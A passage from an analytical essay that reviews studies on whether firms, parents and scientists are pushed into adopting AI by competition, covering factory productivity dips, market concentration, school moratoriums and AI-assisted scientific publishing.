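The 44% figure relies on a survey that asked plant managers what kept them from using AI. About 12% blamed a lack of expertise. McElheran and colleagues assume that not having this complaint leads a factory to use more AI but is otherwise unrelated to how well it runs. Factories without the complaint scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. Scaling this up to a full standard deviation of AI use means multiplying the difference in output by twelve, which gives a loss large enough to wipe out an average factory's entire profit.

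Multiplying by twelve also weakens the method, because it magnifies any other link between the managers' answers and productivity by the same factor. As a check, McElheran and colleagues looked at workshops that make one-off products, where AI has too few repeated cases to learn from. There the managers' answers predicted neither AI use nor productivity, which is reassuring. They also say that the 44% applies only to marginal adopters, which were about 3% of the factories and had mostly digitised less than others. The figure suggests that adopting AI can seriously harm a badly prepared factory. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical adopter's experience.

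McElheran and colleagues call this pattern a productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips after adoption and later climbs above its starting point. For example, an algorithm that tunes a production line has to try out settings, and some of them spoil output while it learns. Managers may also keep the old line running as a backup. The study found that AI use led factories to pile up half-finished goods, buy robots and cut staff. Factories at least 25 years old also dropped management routines that had served them well, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures. By the study's estimate, this accounts for about half of their productivity loss. Younger factories showed no clear loss.

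Adopters later gained ground, but only slightly. Among firms that survived to 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 increased their employment by 0.8% relative to others over four years, while the sector shrank by 1.5%. Their sales grew 0.5% more and their sales per worker 0.3% more. The measures differ slightly from those for the earlier period, but a gain of 0.3% doesn't make up for a loss of about 2%, so the average adopter had probably not recovered by 2021.

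The study's estimates imply that firms under about 13 years old gained from AI even between 2012 and 2017, while older firms lost. Firms with an unusually strong focus on new products and markets lost less than half as much as the average. An established manufacturer that held back in those years therefore faced little threat from other established manufacturers, though it may have had reason to worry about start-ups.

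Even these growth figures may overstate the benefits of AI, because they exclude firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues warn that their evidence on later growth is weaker than that on early losses. They don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the early losses last.

### Studies that find gains

Aldasoro and colleagues did more than adjust for size and profits. They matched each European firm with the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size class, based on investment, financing, innovation and management. If most of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. Local events at the European firm, such as hiring a manager who both buys AI and raises sales, could not have influenced the American firms' choices. Using this method, they estimated that AI raised sales per employee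 by about 4%, with a margin of error from just above zero to nearly 8%. Employment didn't fall, and the gains were larger in medium and large firms and in those that also spent on software, data or training.

A European firm that resembles American adopters is likely to be innovative and to monitor its performance closely, and both habits can raise productivity without AI. When Aldasoro and colleagues used the American comparison without adjusting for assets, profits, debt and investment, the gap was again about 16%. Nearly all of the drop to 4% therefore comes from those adjustments rather than from the American comparison. The true effect of AI could easily be smaller than 4%.

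Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and describes the productivity effects as positive on average but still limited. Only six of the studies compare firms that build their own AI with firms that buy it. In one of these, Calvino and Fontanelli's study of France, the productivity advantage of firms that built their own AI remained after correcting for selection, but that of firms that bought it did not. This difference matters for the trap because most firms considering AI are deciding whether to buy it.

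Random assignment is the best way to deal with selection. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomly chose some of the founders of 515 fast-growing start-ups and showed them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This prompted the founders to look for uses in more parts of the business. Their start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted about 40% less outside investment and no more staff than the rest.

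These gains are much larger than any found among established companies, and stronger founders cannot explain them because the start-ups were assigned at random. But the experiment doesn't show what happens to firms that don't use AI, because it compares start-ups that learned more about using AI with start-ups that were free to use it but had to work it out for themselves. The extra revenue was also concentrated in the top tenth of firms, so a typical start-up gained much less than the average.

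Other measures give mixed results. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, used the dates when firms installed AI products and found that adopters went on to file more patents than non-adopters, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. Comparing firms before and after installation removes fixed differences between them, but a firm may install AI because it is about to expand its research. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found that among the largest American listed companies, heavier users of AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. They did not try to isolate cause and effect in that comparison, and they note that firms with less productive staff may have more reason to want AI.

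Most companies have not yet adopted AI, and most have not seen it change their profits. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, put the American adoption rate at about 18% in August. By December it was 25%, and above 60% in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's article on Goldman's layoff count. Such figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. Castellacci cites one in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it for any business purpose. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

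For now, the typical American business that doesn't use AI competes mostly with others that don't. That could change quickly. AI systems are also far more capable today than the ones in the factory study. A firm that buys a writing assistant has to change less than a factory that automates its production line, so the dip may be shallower for office work. No study has yet followed adopters of the latest systems long enough to find out.

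### Do the abstainers lose anything?

A gap between adopters and abstainers can open without the abstainers losing anything. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100 and one adopts AI. The adopter's sales might rise to 104 while its rival's stay at 100, or the adopter's might stay at 100 while its rival's fall to 96. The percentage gap is almost the same, but only the second case could be a trap, because there the firm that held back lost sales. Comparing adopters with abstainers does not distinguish the two cases, and none of the company studies above measures how much business adopters took from rivals that held back.

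The only spillover McElheran and colleagues measured was a benefit. Factories that did not use AI had about 40% higher output per worker if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere, perhaps because knowledge travelled between sites. This estimate relies on the same managers' answers as the 44% loss, so it deserves the same caution. It also covers only factories within the same firm, which share the gains, and does not measure effects on competitors.

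Firooz and colleagues offer more direct evidence about rivals, using market shares among listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where hiring for AI skills grew unusually fast also became more concentrated. An increase of one standard deviation in the growth of such hiring was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025 the link was practically zero. They explain this with a model in which AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first, and they expand at the expense of others. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of the market. In the model, the turning point comes when about 15% of firms use AI, a level the United States has already passed.

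This result is hopeful for small firms that adopt late. It is less informative about firms that never adopt, since a shift in market share does not show whether the firms that lost share used no AI or were just weaker users of it. The firms that later hired for AI were also already larger in 2010, so selection may explain part of the early link.

Direct evidence of harm comes from individual artists. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examines Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime and manga art, before and after the launch of a well-known image generator. It focuses on the majority of established artists, who did not make AI their main tool. Illustrators in this group posted significantly less after the launch, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often, which can reduce an artist's income. Comic artists suffered less because comics need a consistent style across panels. That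 protection may weaken as image generators improve.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found something similar on an image marketplace that began to accept AI-made work. AI images crowded out the production of other images, while the quality and variety available rose. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg said that sellers who had not been very competitive were being squeezed out, and added, "Is that a bad thing? I'm not sure." Goldberg and Lam don't think their findings justify a ban.

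Those who hold back from AI can fall behind quickly where its output directly replaces theirs. A picture costs almost nothing to generate, buyers see it next to the human one, and sellers don't have to reorganise a factory to offer it. Few companies sell anything so easy to replace. Even for the artists, losing attention isn't enough to establish a trap, because the studies don't show that those who adopted AI would have preferred that nobody had.

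### Learning what rivals are doing

If fear of falling behind drives adoption, a company that learns its rivals are further ahead than it thought should speed up its own adoption. Cullen and colleagues tested this on roughly 3,000 Italian firms, as described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*. They asked each firm what share of its competitors used AI or robots. Then they gave a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure for firms of the same size in the same sector, and asked about plans for 2027.

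The firms had underestimated their rivals' use by 24.6 percentage points on average. Those that learned the true figure raised their estimates and made more plans to use robots, but their plans for AI hardly changed. The researchers suggest that about half of the firms intended to use AI by 2027 anyway, which left less room for an increase. They also think a rival's decision to buy robots is easier to interpret. Italian manufacturers have used robots for decades, so a competitor who buys them presumably knows they are profitable, whereas one who buys AI may just be experimenting.

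The experiment's result for AI does not settle whether firms face competitive pressure to adopt it. A prisoner's dilemma like that of the two translation agencies would produce the same result, because news about a rival gives a firm no reason to change its plans. The result would also be the same if firms ignored their rivals' AI because they had not lost any customers to it. The result does count against an assurance game. If many Italian firms had been abstaining only because they thought their rivals were, learning the true figure should have changed their plans.

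Firms' reaction to rivals' robots is not clear evidence of a trap either. A firm may copy a rival because it fears losing customers, or because the rival's choice suggests that robots work. Only the first motive fits a trap, and the study could not fully separate the two.

A company that underestimates its rivals' use of AI by a quarter of the market probably feels little pressure from it, and might blame lost orders on something else. It would also be unable to police an agreement to hold back. Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments publish accurate figures to encourage adoption. That makes sense if firms are missing out on a useful technology, but it could make matters worse if they are in a race they would rather avoid.

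### "Adopt or Be Undercut"

Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, argues that companies have no real choice about adopting AI. In this account, directors' duty to run their organisations efficiently pushes them towards AI. Once some companies have adopted it, their lower costs become the benchmark, and competition drives out those that can't match it, including all that abstain. *Adopt or Be Undercut* also argues that companies that merely add AI to their existing work face a separate trap, and that under certain conditions the market ends up with companies designed around AI from the start.

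The step about directors is easier to doubt. A duty to be efficient is a duty to adopt things that work, so in 2017 it would have given the managers of a 40-year-old American factory a decent reason to wait. It might favor adoption for a start-up, or for a firm whose rivals have already made the mistakes.

Companies that adopt AI can undercut competitors only if it lowers their costs, and the European study suggests the difference has been small. Adopters sold about 4.1% more per employee, but they also paid each employee about 3.3% more. Wages per euro of sales therefore fell by less than 1%, before counting what the AI cost, which is too little to drive a competitor out of business. Both estimates are uncertain, and newer systems may save far more. But to force competitors out, the savings would have to be large enough to show up in prices, and so far no one has found savings that large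 across ordinary companies.

Ziekenoppasser-Powell's examples are the use of AI by British courts, the disruption of content distribution, and professional services that rely on knowledge. Courts are a poor example, because a slow court doesn't lose its cases to a cheaper one. Content is a better example, because on image platforms, at least, those who held back from AI did lose business to a product that cost much less to make. The evidence falls well short of supporting the argument as a general account of companies in 2026, but the argument may turn out to be right about trades in which AI can deliver the finished product.

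### Complex companies and complex tools

In these studies, the clearest losses from complexity came from the complexity of the company rather than that of the AI. Old factories depend on routines that fit together, and losses were worst where AI disrupted those routines. Factories that make a few products in a continuous flow had a smaller dip, too small to distinguish from zero. Drawing on research into earlier business computing, Castellacci likewise expects a technology to cost more to adapt the more complex and unusual its use is.

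The same peculiarity can protect a company once the system works. According to Castellacci, the accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of records from past software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants saved about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the assistant, but not the records or the work of choosing which to include. Shops buy standard recommendation services to avoid falling behind, but Castellacci expects them to gain no advantage, because their rivals can have the same service.

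This fits Rivkin's argument that rivals struggle to copy a success built on many connected decisions. But the start-up experiment suggests that much of the know-how can be taught, since founders nearly doubled their average revenue after learning how other firms had reorganised. Start-ups have few old routines in the way, so the same lessons might do less for a factory with decades-old ones.

None of this shows that a more complex AI system gives its user a bigger advantage than a simple one. A rough comparison using the American factory data favours the simple tools. With the same adjustments that put AI users 1.3% behind, factories that relied more on plain statistics, such as summary tables and dashboards, were about 1.5% more productive. For statistical forecasting, which is more complex than a dashboard but does not learn by itself, the difference was close to zero. The 1.5% figure is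 only weakly significant, and dashboards have been around for longer than AI, so factories had already had years to get over any initial trouble with them.

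## Parents paying for AI because other children have it

The Italian firms hardly changed their plans for AI when they learned how many of their rivals used it. Parents seem to care more about what others do. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that parents would pay over 60% more for an AI subscription if most other teenagers used AI than if few did. A warning that AI could harm their child's learning barely changed what they would pay, but it made more of them wish that no student used AI.

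### How the researchers measured demand

For the two main experiments in spring 2025, the researchers recruited 1,992 parents of children aged 13 to 18 through the online platform Prolific. The first experiment, with 993 parents, covered the United States, and the second added Britain and Canada. The product was three months of Claude Pro, a paid chatbot plan, worth $60.

People can answer carelessly when a survey asks what they would pay for something, because nobody has to pay. Bursztyn and colleagues gave parents a reason to answer carefully by acting on the answers of one parent in a hundred. Each parent named the most she would give up for the subscription. The researchers then drew a random cash bonus for each parent whose answer counted. She got the subscription if her figure was higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise.

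She does best to state the subscription's true value to her. Suppose that is $25. If she says $40 and the bonus is $30, she gets the subscription but misses out on $30, which she would have preferred. If she says $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription she values at $25. About half of the parents failed a question about how this worked and could not continue.

Each parent named four dollar amounts, one for each scenario in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told parents that the scenario closest to the truth would decide the prize. Actual use was above 70% almost everywhere, so in practice only the 80% answer counted, though parents didn't know this. The AI company offered no gift subscriptions, so winners received $60 and a link to sign up. If parents had known they would receive cash, they would have had a reason to name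 $60 whatever they thought of AI, but the average amounts they named were far lower.

Before giving their figures, all the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students use it. A randomly chosen half also read that high-school students who had access to a chatbot scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

### What parents would pay, and what they wanted for everyone

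The average parent would pay about $17 if 20% of teenagers used AI and about $28 if 80% did, an increase of $1.83 for every ten percentage points.

Parents who read the warning lowered their estimate of AI's effect on students' skills by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations, compared with the others, and on average they now expected harm. Yet they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about $2.50. Among parents who had read the warning, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

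Showing parents four boxes marked 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% may have prompted them to write rising numbers. The final version of *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026) includes a smaller experiment in which each of 186 parents saw only one scenario. Those shown a scenario where 20% of teenagers used AI would pay $17.98 on average, while those shown 80% would pay $26.02, about 45% more. The pressure therefore seems real but may be somewhat weaker than the main result suggests.

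The warning had more effect in the second experiment, which left out the sentence about AI's benefits. There, the warning reduced what parents would pay by $4.22, or about 19%, and made them about a third less responsive to other teenagers' use. A later experiment with a stronger warning, based on a report that AI's risks in education may outweigh its benefits, also reduced demand. In both experiments, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI. So a warning can lower demand, at least when it is strong or when parents have not just been reminded of AI's benefits for their child, though advertising reminds them often.

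### Social pressure or a sign of quality

Parents might be willing to pay more for AI when other children have it because they take its popularity as a sign that it is good, as diners do when they choose a busy restaurant. That would explain their willingness to pay without a trap. But if parents thought better of AI because others used it, they should also be less keen to ban it, and two follow-up experiments tested this.

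In the first study, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban differed by only two percentage points, although with so few parents the true difference could have been more than ten. In the second study, 674 parents read that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, figures drawn from earlier surveys. Those who saw the higher figure raised their own estimate of teenagers' use by 15 points. But they rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, their support for a ban was much the same, and they did not consider AI skills more important for their child's future.

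This counts against the restaurant explanation, though not conclusively. Neither follow-up asked parents what they would pay, so the evidence that other children's use raises demand comes from different groups of parents than the evidence that it does not change their opinions of quality.

The researchers also asked 458 parents in the first experiment why they let their child use AI although they would prefer that no student did. About 20% gave answers that amounted to social pressure, such as not wanting the child to fall behind. That was the most common reason, but only about 9% of all parents in the experiment gave it. Another 13% said they limited or supervised the use, and 11% said they had no control over it. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the 20% as a minimum, which is reasonable because many parents gave an opinion about AI but no reason. But they also counted parents who said that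 teenagers need to learn to use AI because it is everywhere now, which could be about preparing for adult life rather than keeping up with classmates.

### The study behind the warning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment behind the warning. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

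The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups. One practised with books and notes only. Another also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor version of the same model, whose instructions included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full answer.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
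|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores and avoided nearly all the harm, but it didn't improve exam scores.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, traces the harm to copying. Students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and its reply was correct only 51% of the time. The students did not do especially badly in the exam on the kinds of problem the chatbot had got wrong, which suggests that its faulty reasoning had not misled them. They didn't notice the harm and thought they had learned as much as the students without AI.

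The warning made these results sound worse than they were. It used the phrase "access to GPT for learning", and parents had read in an earlier question that students had this access throughout the semester, but students used it only for part of four sessions and took each exam straight afterwards. The study shows that they learned less in those sessions, not that AI eroded skills they already had or that the gap lasted. Today's chatbots would rarely get such problems wrong, so they would probably raise practice scores further and make copying even more tempting. The effect on exam scores is unclear.

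Students without AI fell behind during practice sessions, but in the exam they did better than students who had used the ordinary chatbot and as well as those who had used the tutor version. Where a supervised exam decides who gets a university place, parents who buy unrestricted AI to protect their child's rank may be lowering it. As with the two translation agencies that underestimated the cost of adopting AI, accurate information could be enough to change their minds. There is a trap only if grades depend on work that students can do with AI, such as essays written at home.

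The complexity of the AI system does little to stop other families from catching up with early users, because any family can buy the same subscription in a few minutes. The gain in the Turkish classrooms also vanished as soon as the students had to work without the AI.

### Which parents are in a trap

Bursztyn and colleagues set out a model of parents' choices, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that when classmates use AI, a child without it loses standing worth $25 to her parents. If she uses it too, she wins back the $25 and gets real help with her work, worth another $25. The subscription costs $20. Her parents then compare these outcomes:

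| | AI does no lasting harm | AI costs her skills worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone uses AI | +5 | −15 |
| Everyone except her uses AI | −25 | −25 |

In both columns her parents buy the subscription once the others have it, because being the only ones to abstain is the worst outcome. In the second column only, they would prefer that nobody used AI. A warning can therefore lead parents to support a ban without stopping them from buying, as in the first experiment.

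The model explains the amounts less well. In the example, the most these parents would pay falls from $50 to $30 once they learn of the harm, but the real parents hardly lowered their maximum. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a child's own skills may matter less when everyone else's have declined too. A simpler explanation is that about 95% of the teenagers already used AI, mostly in free versions, so refusing a premium plan would have done little to protect them.

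Of the parents who had not read the warning, 56% did not want a world without AI. Most of them presumably thought that AI gave students something besides an edge over classmates, so by their own judgment they were not in a trap. If schoolwork were purely a contest for rank, AI would give students no real help, and every parent who paid for it would prefer a world without it, if only to save the money. The trap exists only for parents who both feel the pressure and would prefer a ban, though other parents can still pull them into it, as the determined adopter does in Dasdan's example of unequal players.

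Even the figures of 44% and 57% are weak evidence, because parents could say they preferred a ban without having to take a chatbot away from a child. The answers also depend on what parents are asked. In another follow-up, 56% of parents supported banning programs that solve maths problems for students, but only 39% supported banning a structured AI tutor. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 57.6% of parents want schools to include lessons on responsible AI use across all classes, which is hard to reconcile with a majority for keeping AI away from every student. A better test would put money at stake, for example by asking parents how much they would accept, or pay, for every teenager at the school, including their own, to lose access.

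For many parents, the situation looks more like an assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma to which Bursztyn and colleagues compare it. In the follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if none of the child's classmates did. Parents' valuations also suggest an assurance game. At $25, a parent with average valuations would decline the subscription when 20% of other teenagers use AI and buy it when 80% do. At $10, she would buy it in both cases. For parents who would hold back if others did, a credible assurance that other families will hold back could be enough.

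### School rules and the problem of homework

A school-wide rule could provide that assurance, but until recently few schools had strict ones. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 58% had no written policy on AI. While 48% encouraged students to use it within rules, 46% discouraged it without banning it.

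Some large cities have since gone further. In September 2026, New York announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade (about age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Campaigners and most of the City Council had wanted two years, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026). Los Angeles suspended AI on school devices within hours of New York's announcement, and candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, as Axios reported in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

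Rivalry between families played little part in the arguments for New York's moratorium. In the city's record of the launch, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need to wrestle with hard problems themselves. He added that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for younger students came from companies selling AI. Council member Lincoln Restler described dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs at school to learn to read. A ban in schools largely solves the problem for those parents, because the schools had introduced the AI.

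It does much less for parents like those in the experiments. Their children were 13 to 18, and New York's high-school students may still use five approved programs under supervision for up to 45 minutes a week. The city's rules, in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, cover software that schools use and don't limit what a child does at home with the family's own subscription. The Los Angeles rule applies to school devices. But students mostly use AI outside class. Principals in Campos and Singleton's survey thought 37% of their students used it for homework help, and 88% of the principals said it never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

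Schools can't see which students use a chatbot at home. Nearly half of the principals reported no disciplinary action over AI, which may mean that few students misuse it or that few teachers can prove it. Parents can see more, but some in the experiments said they had no control over their child's use. Supervision at home may also be unequal. *Structuring the AI-enabled home learning environment*, a study of families' use of AI, links higher family income and education to parents' digital skills, which may make a child's use easier to manage.

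Schools have more control over what counts towards a grade. If students write their essays and sit their tests in class, using AI at home no longer improves their marks directly, and the Turkish results suggest that copying from it would lower them. Parents would have less reason to fear other children's subscriptions, and nobody would need to police homework. But students would do fewer long projects, which teach things that a timed test can't.

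Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools could instead adopt structured AI tools for everyone, or that families could agree to opt out together. Shared tools would suit those who object to bans, such as Bellwether, whose *Agency in the Algorithm* argues that all-or-nothing rules leave students poorly prepared. Parents object less to structured tools, and the Turkish version did almost no harm, but staff there watched the students to make sure they opened nothing else. At home, a student whose AI tutor won't give the answer can ask an ordinary chatbot. About three-quarters of the schools in the principals' survey also had no contract for a structured tool.

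A city's rule still leaves its students competing for university places with students from elsewhere. Competition from private schools may matter less than it seems, because Campos and Singleton found that private and charter schools had done less than ordinary public schools to build AI into their work. However, their survey doesn't show how much the schools' students use AI at home. New York's advisory group will report in April 2027. The school system has so far described an evaluation plan only for the high-school programs, so the city may not find out whether families of younger children have responded to the moratorium by buying less AI or more.

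## Scientists: more papers for each user, a narrower field for all

Scientists compete for limited jobs and grants, and committees often judge them by how much they publish and how often others cite their work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as much as those who didn't, and were cited far more often. But the AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics than the rest. If AI caused these differences, each scientist could gain by using it while science as a whole explored less.

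### How the study recognised AI

No register exists of papers that relied on AI, so Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify them from their titles and abstracts. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI appear.

The model first learned to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. It then rated every journal and conference in the database, and those scoring above 80% supplied better examples for a second round of training. In the end, it flagged 310,957 papers (0.75% of the total) as AI-assisted.

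Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, three experts to each paper, without seeing the model's classifications. The experts agreed almost perfectly. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

"AI" here mostly means older methods. The most common included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Large language models also counted as AI, but a biologist who drafts papers with ChatGPT without mentioning it is classed as a non-user.

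| | Users of AI | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 3.02 times as many | |
| Citations per year | 4.84 times as many | |
| Junior scientists who go on to lead a project | 45% | About 40% |
| Average time until they do | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |

The gap in the chance of leading a project is statistically weak. Scientists usually want a result that would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Hao and colleagues accepted one in five, and only four of the six disciplines met that threshold. The gap of 1.37 years in career speed is statistically much stronger. The smaller teams may also matter to newcomers. Junior scientists who use AI seem to advance faster, but teams that use it have fewer junior places.

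### Do productive scientists adopt first?

As with companies, the most successful scientists may simply be the first to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues therefore compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and AI users still did better. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

That comparison may still be skewed by how users are counted. The career analysis counts as a user anyone who has published an AI-assisted paper. Suppose AI had no effect on output and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of being AI-assisted. A scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers a 31% chance. Users would have more papers on average just because prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If Hao and colleagues sorted scientists the same way when they compared output,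 part of the threefold gap comes from the sorting.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed the same scientists over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences in talent or ambition. They used 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review. To identify AI-assisted writing, they had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the word patterns of the two versions. They dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first paper whose abstract showed the AI patterns.

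After that date, adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, relative to similar scientists who had not adopted. The gain was largest for people likely to find English hard. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, and those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries between 24% and 46%. Some of the adopters' gain therefore comes from scientists catching up after language had held them back, rather than pulling ahead.

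Selection could still bias the results. Adoption always falls in a month when the scientist posted a paper, and people often publish in bursts, so output could look higher around that date even without AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that AI caused the increase. A gain of 36% to 60% is more believable than a threefold one, although it applies to AI as a writing aid rather than as a research method.

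### Good prose stops being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' writing by the length of sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were slightly more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, perhaps because researchers who took care over their sentences had also taken care over their research. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published.

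Many of the papers had been online for only a few months when the study ended, so publication is a rough test of quality. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

This hurts scientists who don't use AI, even if they never lose a job to someone who does. A careful author can no longer stand out by writing well, and reviewers have to read further into a paper to tell that it is weak. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on authors' reputations and universities instead, which would penalise many of the outsiders whom AI had helped with their English.

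### Has science become narrower?

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers and 1,000 others from a field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. In symbols, for papers at points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with centre *c*, the range is

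max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Five papers on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have their centre at 4 and a range, the distance from the centre to the furthest paper, of 6. Moving the last paper to 5 shifts the centre to 3 and cuts the range to 2, so one unusual paper can change the range a lot. Hao and colleagues reduced this effect by repeating the draw 1,000 times in each field. The typical range of the AI-assisted papers was 4.63% smaller, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI-assisted work was also concentrated on fewer problems by a second measure, which does not depend on the furthest paper.

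The paper's abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. The comparison doesn't establish that, because it sets AI-assisted papers against other papers, not science with AI against science without it. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, probably resemble one another anyway. AI-assisted papers are also under 1% of the total, so they could cover a narrow range of topics while the rest of science carried on as before. For a whole field to narrow, they would have to replace more unusual work.

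Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier study cite each other. If five such papers have three of the ten possible citations among them, the rate is 30%. The rate was 22% lower for papers that cited AI-assisted work. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds" of scientists who gather around a popular result, take little notice of one another and sometimes duplicate each other's work. A less worrying explanation may be that people in unrelated fields borrow the same technique and have no reason to cite each other. That would fit another finding, that papers citing an AI-assisted study cover a range of topics about 3.5% wider.

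The availability of data may best explain why AI-assisted work clusters on the same topics. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, and that a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. AI could therefore broaden science by supplying data where there were none. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures laboratories have not yet worked out, seems to have done this. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no such shift in early drug development.

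Language models may also broaden what scientists read. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, adopters cited more books, as well as more recent and slightly less famous papers.

### Who pays for an extra paper

The case for a trap is stronger for the volume of papers than for their topics. Suppose 1,000 scientists in a field each submit four papers a year, and each paper takes other scientists in the field 15 hours to review. Each scientist then spends an average of 60 hours a year reviewing. If AI lets everyone submit six papers, that rises to 90 hours. Universities have no more posts to fill, and everyone's output has risen equally, so if output decides who gets the posts, the same people will get them.

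No scientist can avoid this by holding back alone. A scientist who submits two fewer papers saves the field 30 hours but personally gets back less than two minutes of that, and may end up without a job. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago project page for the Nature study, makes a similar point about topics, arguing that local incentives push scientists to refine what is already known.

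The extra papers have some value. If the additional two are as good as the first four, the field gets 50% more knowledge for 50% more reviewing, and scientists might gladly accept that. They would be in a trap only if the extra papers were worth less than the time they take to write and check. Because the papers have value, few scientists would want everyone to give up AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of scientists on one of its ChatGPT plans, reports that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists might all prefer instead that everyone checked what AI produced.

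### How skipping checks becomes normal

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, sets out how a group could end up not checking. Hila distinguishes five ways of using AI, from treating its output as something to argue with to accepting it by default, and reduces the conflict between users to a prisoner's dilemma. With invented payoffs for two scientists, it looks like this:

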